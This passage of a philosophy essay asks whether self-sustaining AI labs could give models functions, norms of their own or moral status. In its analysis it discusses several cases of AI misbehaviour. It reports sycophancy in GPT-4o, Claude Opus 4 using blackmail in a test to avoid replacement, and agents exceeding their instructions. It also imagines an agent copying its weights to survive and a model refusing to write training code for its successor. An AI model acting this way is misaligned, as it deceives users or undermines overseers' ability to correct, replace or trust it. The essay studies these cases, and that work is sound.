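3. An algorithm operates in a "small world", in which somebody has already defined every variable. An organism lives in a large one, and must work out what is relevant before it can solve anything.

The self-manufacture premise is true of a language model, considered as weights or as a running program, but not of the whole system in the thought experiment, which makes its own computing environment. Goals are harder to classify. The models might still pursue objectives that people set long ago, but the industry would last only if its activity renewed its parts, such as the pumps.

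Jaeger extends the point about hardware to robots, because a robot's software does not produce its sensors and motors in the way that a cell's genes produce its enzymes. To overcome this, he argues, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware for its own purposes. He sees three obstacles: nobody knows what kind of computer would have purposes of its own, computing would have to give up the strict separation of software from hardware, and materials would have to become much more flexible.

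The thought experiment includes an ordinary version of the loop, in which design software produces the chips that later run it. The software is separable from those chips, since it would also run on others, but separable things can still depend on each other. Biologists have moved the whole genome of one species of bacterium into cells of another, and those cells then became the first species. Nobody takes this to show that bacteria don't make themselves.

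A gene also specifies just the sequence of a protein's building blocks. The protein folds into a working shape only in the regulated interior of a cell. Jaeger treats this dependence as a difference between cells and machines. But chip plants seem to resemble cells in this respect, because even a perfect design file yields only scrap unless the plant keeps its air, water and temperature within narrow limits.

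If the small-world premise is right, the system would eventually meet a problem that none of its variables covered, fail to recognise it, and break down. No such system could then last, though it would still be closed while it worked. Jaeger's flat claim in 2023 that algorithms cannot deal with ill-defined situations looks too strong now that models find obscure faults in clusters with little guidance. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at this sort of work, and a lab running for a century without people would face a great deal of it.

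### Objections from embodied theories of mind

Some philosophers who study the mind as part of a living body reach a similar conclusion about language models. They hold that an autonomous agent must produce or sustain itself, set its own norms, and initiate its own interactions with its surroundings. In their view, a language model fails the first requirement because its own activity neither produces it nor changes it, as ordinary use leaves its weights the same.

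This seems right about the model. If the rest of the industry kept a model in service, the model would not be acting, just as a hospital patient is not acting when a nurse keeps him alive. But the industry would be the product of its own activity.

Estrada (2018), in *Conscious Enactive Computation*, defends machines at the level of the program against the usual complaint that computers do not build themselves. A dishwasher on a timer has behavioural autonomy because it controls what it does, but it lacks the constitutive autonomy of an organism, which builds itself. Estrada replies that the more basic kind of closure is a path through a system's possible states that returns to where it began, and that computers follow such paths all the time. But water that freezes and thaws, Estrada's own example, also follows such a path, so the proposal would count far too many systems as closed. The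 thought experiment doesn't need the proposal anyway, since its computers do build computers.

### Slow decay

Another common argument is that living things, unlike machines, are precarious. A cell must constantly replace its proteins to survive, whereas the parts of a dismantled computer can lie on a bench for years. Jaeger similarly argues that an algorithm spends no energy to persist, and that storing, erasing and reloading it does not affect how it works.

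This is true of software over a few years, but over a century something has to use energy to copy the file to new disks. Some biological parts also last well without the whole. Enzymes keep for months in washing powder, and bacterial spores can lie dormant for years and then start growing again.

How long a part lasts matters less than how its lifetime compares with the time needed to make another. The figures below are rough:

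| Part | Typical lifetime | Time to make one | Lifetime divided by time to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein in a human cell | 2 days | 3 minutes | About 1,000 |
| Red blood cell | 120 days | 7 days | 17 |
| AI chip | 5 years | 4 months | 15 |
| Chip plant | 25 years | 3 years | 8 |

By this measure, a chip is about as precarious as a red blood cell, and a chip plant is more precarious, though both decay more slowly. The 2015 definition of dependence sets no limit on how slow a process may be, so their slower decay seems to be only a difference of time scale.

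The effect of stopping activity is closer to a difference of kind. A cell decays when its activity stops, whereas a chip would last longer switched off because running causes most of its wear. The industry could probably close for a month and start again, which a heart could not do. This distinction is also not sharp, though, because spores can lie dormant and revive, and some machines would have to stay on to restart the others.

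Software is the hardest machine part to call precarious, because it goes out of date mainly when other things change. If the plants kept making the same chip for a century, the original training code and the weights might never need replacing. The code path, which comes closest to closure in present labs, would then have the least to renew.

### When machines could sustain their own industry

Cotra (2026) suggests in *Self-sufficient AI* that an AI population able to survive and grow indefinitely without people is plausible within 5 to 10 years (2031 to 2036). She offers it as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term whose meaning people dispute.

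In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He gives no date for such an economy, and writes that nobody knows whether AGI, meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He thinks current systems are not close, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

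Binder's estimate uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds robots and chips to the goods the economy must produce, removes human labour, and uses a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. He estimates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change this, because they make up a small fraction of output.

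The calculation assumes no new technology. It also assumes that robots soon follow AGI, since an AI that could do every remote job could also operate machines from a distance, as people have done to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Growth would start slowly, because few autonomous robots exist yet and the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years. Ore is not much of an obstacle, because mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

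Self-maintenance requires far less production than doubling in a year. Suppose a tenth of all machinery wears out each year. To double in a year, the economy must build machinery at a rate of about 79% of its stock a year, with 69% (the natural logarithm of 2) for growth and 10% for replacement. It could therefore replace everything that wears out with little more than an eighth of that output. If Binder's figures are even roughly right, a machine economy could easily produce enough to maintain itself.

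In Forethought's interview about the same estimate, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder also discusses why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A building that lasts fifty years is a poor investment if the same materials could double every year. Today's machines may therefore be durable partly because the economies that make them grow slowly.

Chip-making is the most likely place for such an economy to get stuck. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a world in which AI does all the engineering and planning but has no humanoid robots. It puts ASML's output at about 65 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months, and notes that grinding the optics and assembling the machines takes time however good the plans are. Chip plants are also short of technicians, and AI without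 robots could help by training more people. This is compatible with Binder's estimate, which assumes that the robots exist. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and Meta's repair robots still need people to open doors for them.

Binder's tables also cannot show whether machines could make every necessary part. Each industry's entry averages over thousands of products, so a single lithography mirror that only people could polish would barely affect it. He considers the possibility that people must go on doing one task in twenty, and answers that production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Needing people for those tasks would only slightly change an estimate of growth, but it would rule out closure, because even an economy twenty times the present size would still depend on people.

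## Whether deployed models would gain norms of their own

In a lab that renewed itself, a deployed model would be part of the whole in roughly the way that an organ is part of an animal. Organs can work well or badly by a standard that no designer set. It is tempting to conclude that the same would be true of models, and that a model would then have norms of its own. One can set out the argument like this:

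1. In a closed, differentiated system, the system's conditions of existence are norms for its parts.
2. The lab-and-machines system is closed and differentiated, at least in part.
3. That system produces the deployed model, and the model helps to sustain it.
4. So the model has functions in the system, and it can malfunction.
5. Whatever has functions and can malfunction has norms of its own.
6. So the model has norms of its own.

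The lab-and-machines system again leaves out the staff, except where counting them in would change the answer.

### Whether a model can have functions

Premise 1 rests on the idea that a self-maintaining system has to act in certain ways because it would otherwise cease to exist. Sceptics reply that this "has to" is only conditional. A sandcastle has to stay dry to last, but nobody thinks that it ought to stay dry. Defenders can answer that a sandcastle does nothing to keep itself dry, whereas an animal lasts only because of what it does. This difference is real, but the requirement is still conditional. A hurricane has to keep drawing heat from the sea to last, yet it has no reason to do so. Premise 1 therefore seems acceptable only if a norm is a standard for sorting successes from failures and gives nobody a reason to meet it, which is all that step 4 requires.

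Premise 2 is doubtful for present labs, because their models mostly help people renew things that people could renew without them. We can grant the premise for now and ask later what follows if closure is only partial.

Premise 3 is true of the main models at a large lab, which write training code, generate data and earn money from customers. But whether a model has a function depends on where it works. A design firm that rents Claude did nothing to produce it, so Claude is useful to the firm, as oxygen is to an animal, but has no function there. The same weights would have a function at Anthropic, if the first two premises are true. Mossio and colleagues think useful things are subject to the same kind of norm as functional ones. We can ask what oxygen is for in an animal, but the answer doesn't explain why oxygen exists. Likewise, the design firm can complain that Claude works badly, though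 what Claude does for one small firm hardly explains why Claude exists.

Step 4 also needs a standard by which the model can fail. Mossio and colleagues define dysfunction relative to a class of systems and a regime of self-maintenance, so one has to specify both. Doctors can compare a failing heart with millions of others, but there are only a few large AI labs and they keep changing how they work, so it may be hard to say what a model is supposed to contribute.

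### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had this kind of difficulty with GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model agree with users too readily and praise poor ideas extravagantly, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in a trial before the release had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

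OpenAI treated the flattery as a fault, but on the organizational account, OpenAI's opinion doesn't determine whether it was one. Suppose that flattery makes people use ChatGPT more and keep paying for it. OpenAI spends the revenue on chips and training, which produces more models that flatter. The trait then helps to maintain the organization that produces it, so flattering people would be one of the model's functions. A function in this sense is a contribution to the system, even if it is bad for everyone else.

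Flattery could also cost OpenAI money in the long run, if customers stopped trusting ChatGPT's answers or sued over harm it had encouraged. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The same trait might therefore help maintain OpenAI over a month but damage it over several years. The definition of a function doesn't specify which period counts, and a company has no fixed lifespan to set a natural limit, as an animal does.

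The actual update probably didn't last long enough for its flattery to be a function or a dysfunction. Mossio and Saborido accept that a part can have a function even if it performs it only once and briefly, as long as the effect helps maintain the system. But only about a tenth of monthly subscriptions come up for renewal in three days, and it is not publicly known whether flattery affected any of those renewals. The update's withdrawal doesn't show that flattery was dysfunctional, because a company can give up a profitable trait that its staff think is wrong.

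### The system's norms and the model's own

Premise 5 is false even if the earlier premises are true, because being subject to a norm doesn't make the norm the model's own. A heart is supposed to pump, but that norm comes from the organism, which depends on circulation. Likewise, if a model's function is to write sound training code, that norm comes from the lab's upkeep.

Some parts also have norms of their own. Mossio and Bich hold that a multicellular organism and its cells are both closed, so a cell has to maintain itself and also perform its functions in the body. These requirements can conflict. While a human hand is forming, the cells between the fingers have to die so that the fingers can separate. A cancer cell that ignores a similar signal to die maintains itself but doesn't perform its function in the body. The cell has its own norms because it maintains itself, and it would have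 them even without a function in a larger system, as a bacterium does.

For a norm to be the model's own, then, the model would have to help sustain its own conditions of existence and adjust its conduct to them. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde made this more exact in 2009, when they proposed three conditions for being an agent:

1. Individuality: the system produces itself, or at least sustains itself, as something distinct from its surroundings.
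2. Normativity: what the system needs in order to survive sets norms for its conduct.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to those norms, which makes it the source of its actions.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds its membrane and its internal parts. The way it is built makes sugar good for it and certain other chemicals poisonous. It changes direction according to how much sugar it encounters.

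Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency* (2024). ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because its existence depends on people and their tools. It fails normativity because acting badly does not put its existence at risk, and because its goals come from a loss function, the measure of error that developers use in training. It partly fails asymmetry because it waits for a prompt, although a model can initiate more of its actions when software lets it plan, keep notes and use tools.

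The objection about prompts has weakened. Agents can now work for days on a single instruction, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond their instructions. Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that a language model never recognises its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to. This looks out of date, since newer models often stop partway through a problem, find an error and start again. But the error is only a failure to solve the problem, and the model would run just as well if it never found the error, whereas a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way starves.

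*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system governed by norms from one that others merely evaluate against them. It argues that a system governed by norms must have three mechanisms for managing information and a higher-level one that takes over when those fail. It also argues that a system cannot be governed by norms if its every change of state comes from maximising an objective. That description fits training better than deployment, because a deployed model no longer changes its weights to get a better score. The distinction is still useful for labs, because a grader can evaluate a model against the lab's norms even if those norms govern nothing the model does.

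A system could have norms of its own without a metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think a person's habits can also form a network that sustains itself. For example, a pianist practises because she is a pianist, and she remains one because she practises. A model could in principle have norms of this sort without maintaining the chips it runs on. However, ordinary use doesn't change its weights, so its habits don't grow stronger with use or fade without it. An agent that keeps notes and revises them comes a little closer to having such norms, because what it does now affects what it will tend to do later.

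### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model's warm manner. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The case fits a formula that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s and that Mossio and colleagues want their own account to satisfy. According to Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. After the protests, GPT-4o was in ChatGPT because people had become attached to it, and they had become attached because it was there to talk to. If the trait's bearer is the running service, the trait therefore helped to maintain its bearer for about six months. The weights were not in danger, since OpenAI could keep the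 file whether or not anyone was using it.

But the trait maintained the service very indirectly. GPT-4o's warmth affected users, the users put pressure on OpenAI's managers, and the managers kept some servers running the model. Other people maintained the servers. This is perhaps a closed loop on the 2009 definition, which is loose enough to include a candle flame. It isn't one on the stricter definition, for the same reason that hunters and cooks don't form a closed system. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o also didn't adjust its conduct to the threat of removal, and it would presumably have been just as warm without that threat. Similarly, an old theatre may still be standing because people loved its charm and saved it from demolition, but that doesn't give the theatre norms of its own.

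At least in tests, models can change their behavior in response to this kind of threat. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 read emails saying that another model would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the replacement was called off. This comes closer to interactional asymmetry than anything GPT-4o did. It might be imitation, since Barandiaran and Almendros argue that training on text by people with purposes gives a model's output the structure of purposeful action without giving the model any concern for the goal. Even if the threats were more than imitation, they could only have kept the model running by persuading people to do so.

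Imagine instead an agent that sells its work and uses the income to rent servers. When a provider fails, it copies its weights to another, and when money runs short, it takes on more work. *A Matter of Time* draws on Mark Bickhard's idea that each time a self-maintaining system chooses what to do, it presupposes that the choice will help it continue in its surroundings, and this presupposition can be wrong. The idea applies well to such an agent. If the agent misjudged the market and went broke, it would have failed by a standard that came from its own survival.

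The agent would only weakly satisfy individuality, because the providers' technicians and suppliers would renew all its hardware. But it would have a better claim to norms of its own than a model that performed vital functions in a fully closed lab and did nothing to sustain itself. Being in a closed lab therefore wouldn't give a model its own norms.

### What partial closure would yield

Norms for the parts do depend on closure, and present labs are at best partly closed. One can argue that partial closure yields no norms at all, because the derivation of norms depends on the claim that the system would cease to exist if it stopped acting as it does. According to Mossio and Bich, the water cycle has no goals because outside conditions are enough to keep it going. Similarly, people could maintain a lab's training code without models, only more slowly. The code path would therefore not fail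 if the models stopped contributing, so there is nothing to ground a norm.

An argument for weaker norms starts from the fact that no organism maintains everything it depends on. Mossio and Bich require only that a system's activity maintain "at least some of" the constraints that make it possible. On their view, even a hurricane might be minimally purposive, although outside conditions determine most of what it does. *A Matter of Time* likewise treats agency as a matter of degree, so a group of cells might be only weakly autonomous as a whole but strongly agent-like in how it interacts with its surroundings.

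If we measured the strength of a norm by how much the system's chance of survival would fall without the part's contribution, we would be measuring the part's importance, and an unimportant part can still fail completely. People can live almost normally with one kidney, so losing the other barely changes their chance of survival, but a kidney that has stopped filtering blood has plainly failed. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to be 20% supposed to do something.

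Alternatively, norms might apply in full, but only to parts within the closed portion. This follows fairly naturally from the definition of a function, which ties a part's function to its place in the loop. If the code path were closed, models would be supposed to write sound training code, and code that ruined a training run would be a malfunction. The same norm would not cover a model's answers to customers, because they affect the lab only through people who decide whether to pay. Wrong medical advice would break the developer's rules, and possibly the law, but it would not be a malfunction within the code path.

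The difficulty is choosing the portion. If the portion were only the loop between a flawed grader and the models that learn its flaw, spreading the flaw would count as a function. Ruling this out requires a larger closed system, as in Garson's example of panic disorder.

If the system is a present-day lab excluding its staff, the argument that models have no norms of their own seems the strongest, because people could still manage without the models. That argument would no longer apply to the code path if the staff lost the ability to maintain the code. Models would then have functions there, even if the rest of the lab still depended on people. Including the staff makes the system more nearly closed, but its norms are then the company's, and they apply to a model as they do to any other tool the company makes for its own use.

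### Functions from training, and from designers

A selected-effects theorist can assign functions to models without asking whether any system is closed. Reinforcement learning strengthens dispositions that graders score highly, so a disposition can persist because of its effect on the graders, much as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. The analogy is loose, because training adjusts one set of weights rather than selecting among competing organisms. But labs also train several versions of a model and release the one that tests best, which is selection in a more ordinary sense.

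On this account, the function of the April 2025 flattery was probably to win users' approval, since their approving ratings led training to strengthen it. It seems to have succeeded. Neither conclusion depends on OpenAI's revenue. The model did what training had selected it to do, even if the company chose a bad reward.

Mossio and colleagues expect the two theories to assign the same functions in many biological cases, because an animal's most basic functions are usually old, and selection has had time to act on them. The theories differ when a trait no longer does what it was selected for, or when it makes a contribution for which it was never selected. Such cases may be common in labs, whose needs can change within months. Suppose training made a model good at a programming language that the lab has since abandoned. A selected-effects theorist would say that the skill still has its function,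 while an organizational theorist would say that it has lost it. If the model turns out to be unexpectedly good at repairing the cluster scheduler, the organizational theorist would say that this skill has a function, and the selected-effects theorist would say that it doesn't.

One reason to prefer the organizational account is that it seems not to depend on history. Artiga and Martínez used the example of donkey semen to argue that it does. Mossio and Saborido reply that closure leaves out time. They also point out that explaining a part's existence by its effects need not involve the past, since the part's present or future contributions can count.

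Artiga and Martínez also argue that if the account were independent of history, it could not explain malfunction. A part that contributes nothing would not meet the definition of having a function, so it could not fail to perform one. Mossio and Saborido reply only briefly, pointing to later work. The objection is serious for AI models. Suppose a new model never writes training code that works. To call this a malfunction, we have to say what the model should have contributed, and the obvious comparison is with the models that did the job before it. We can compare a bad heart with the hearts of other living animals, but a lab may have no other current model in the same role. So the organizational account seems to need some history when applied to models.

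On an intention-based account, a model gets its functions from its designers' intentions, as a knife does. This is close to how engineers talk, and it explains why OpenAI could call the flattery a fault without considering revenue. But the relevant intentions can be hard to identify. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that AI systems generally lack a standard normal configuration, and that many chatbots and spam filters have no patent or industry standard. People also expect several things of AI systems, including performance, transparency, fairness and access for users with disabilities, and these expectations can conflict. OpenAI wanted a model that users would rate highly and that would not flatter them, but in April 2025 it failed to achieve both.

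Intentions are even harder to identify when models design other models. If a model writes the grader used to train its successor, the successor's functions might come from the model's intentions, but defending that view requires showing that models have intentions. The functions might instead come from the intentions of the people who gave the model the task, though those people may never have read the grader.

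### A model that declines to help train its successor

Suppose a lab asks its current model to write training code for the next one, and the model declines. The designers wanted it to do such work. However, its own training had strengthened a habit of declining requests that looked dangerous, and something in this request triggered the habit. The theories then give these verdicts:

| Theory | If the successor would have been sound | If the successor would have damaged the lab |
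|---|---|---|
| Selected-effects | The habit worked as selected | The habit worked as selected |
| Intention-based | The model is faulty | The model is faulty |
| Organizational, assuming closure | The refusal is a malfunction, because it interrupts the lab's renewal | The refusal performs a function, because it protects the lab's renewal |

To decide whether a model that declines to build its successor is malfunctioning, a selected-effects theorist would look at the training records, and an intention theorist would ask the designers. The designers might say that they had also wanted a model that would refuse to build something harmful, which would change the verdict when the successor would be damaging. On the organizational account, the verdict depends on the quality of a successor that doesn't exist yet, so there may be no way to tell when the model declines.

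None of these verdicts depends on whether the model was trying to avoid being replaced. If it refused because it expected the successor to replace it, that would be some evidence that it was adjusting its behavior to preserve itself. The refusal could still count as a function or a malfunction in the lab, just as a cell that doesn't die when it should can be maintaining itself while malfunctioning as part of the body.

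### Functions, interests and welfare

A system can have functions without having interests. A heart, for example, has functions but no welfare apart from the animal's. When Mossio and colleagues write that a self-maintaining system's activity has an "intrinsic relevance" for the system, they mean only that the system's existence depends on its activity, not that the system cares what happens to it.

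Some philosophers argue from self-maintenance to moral status. Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), held that every organism, conscious or not, has a good of its own that it pursues, and that this entitles it to moral consideration. He excluded machines because their purposes come from their makers. If a machine's purposes came from its own upkeep, this reason for excluding it would no longer apply.

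Peter Singer and many others reject an earlier step in the argument, because they think only a being capable of suffering or enjoyment has interests. John Basl and Ronald Sandler have argued that if natural selection can give an unconscious organism a good of its own, similar reasoning gives ordinary artefacts one too, which few people would accept. The organizational account faces a similar problem, because a candle flame has norms on the 2009 definition even though blowing out a candle doesn't wrong it.

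Even if self-maintenance gave a system moral status, it would not give that status to every part. In a closed lab, the lab would be the system that maintained itself, and replacing an old model might be good for the lab, as replacing a worn-out enzyme is good for a cell. On this view, a model would have a claim of its own only to the extent that it maintained itself. Whether models can suffer is a separate question, and a model that could suffer would have interests even in a lab where people renewed everything.
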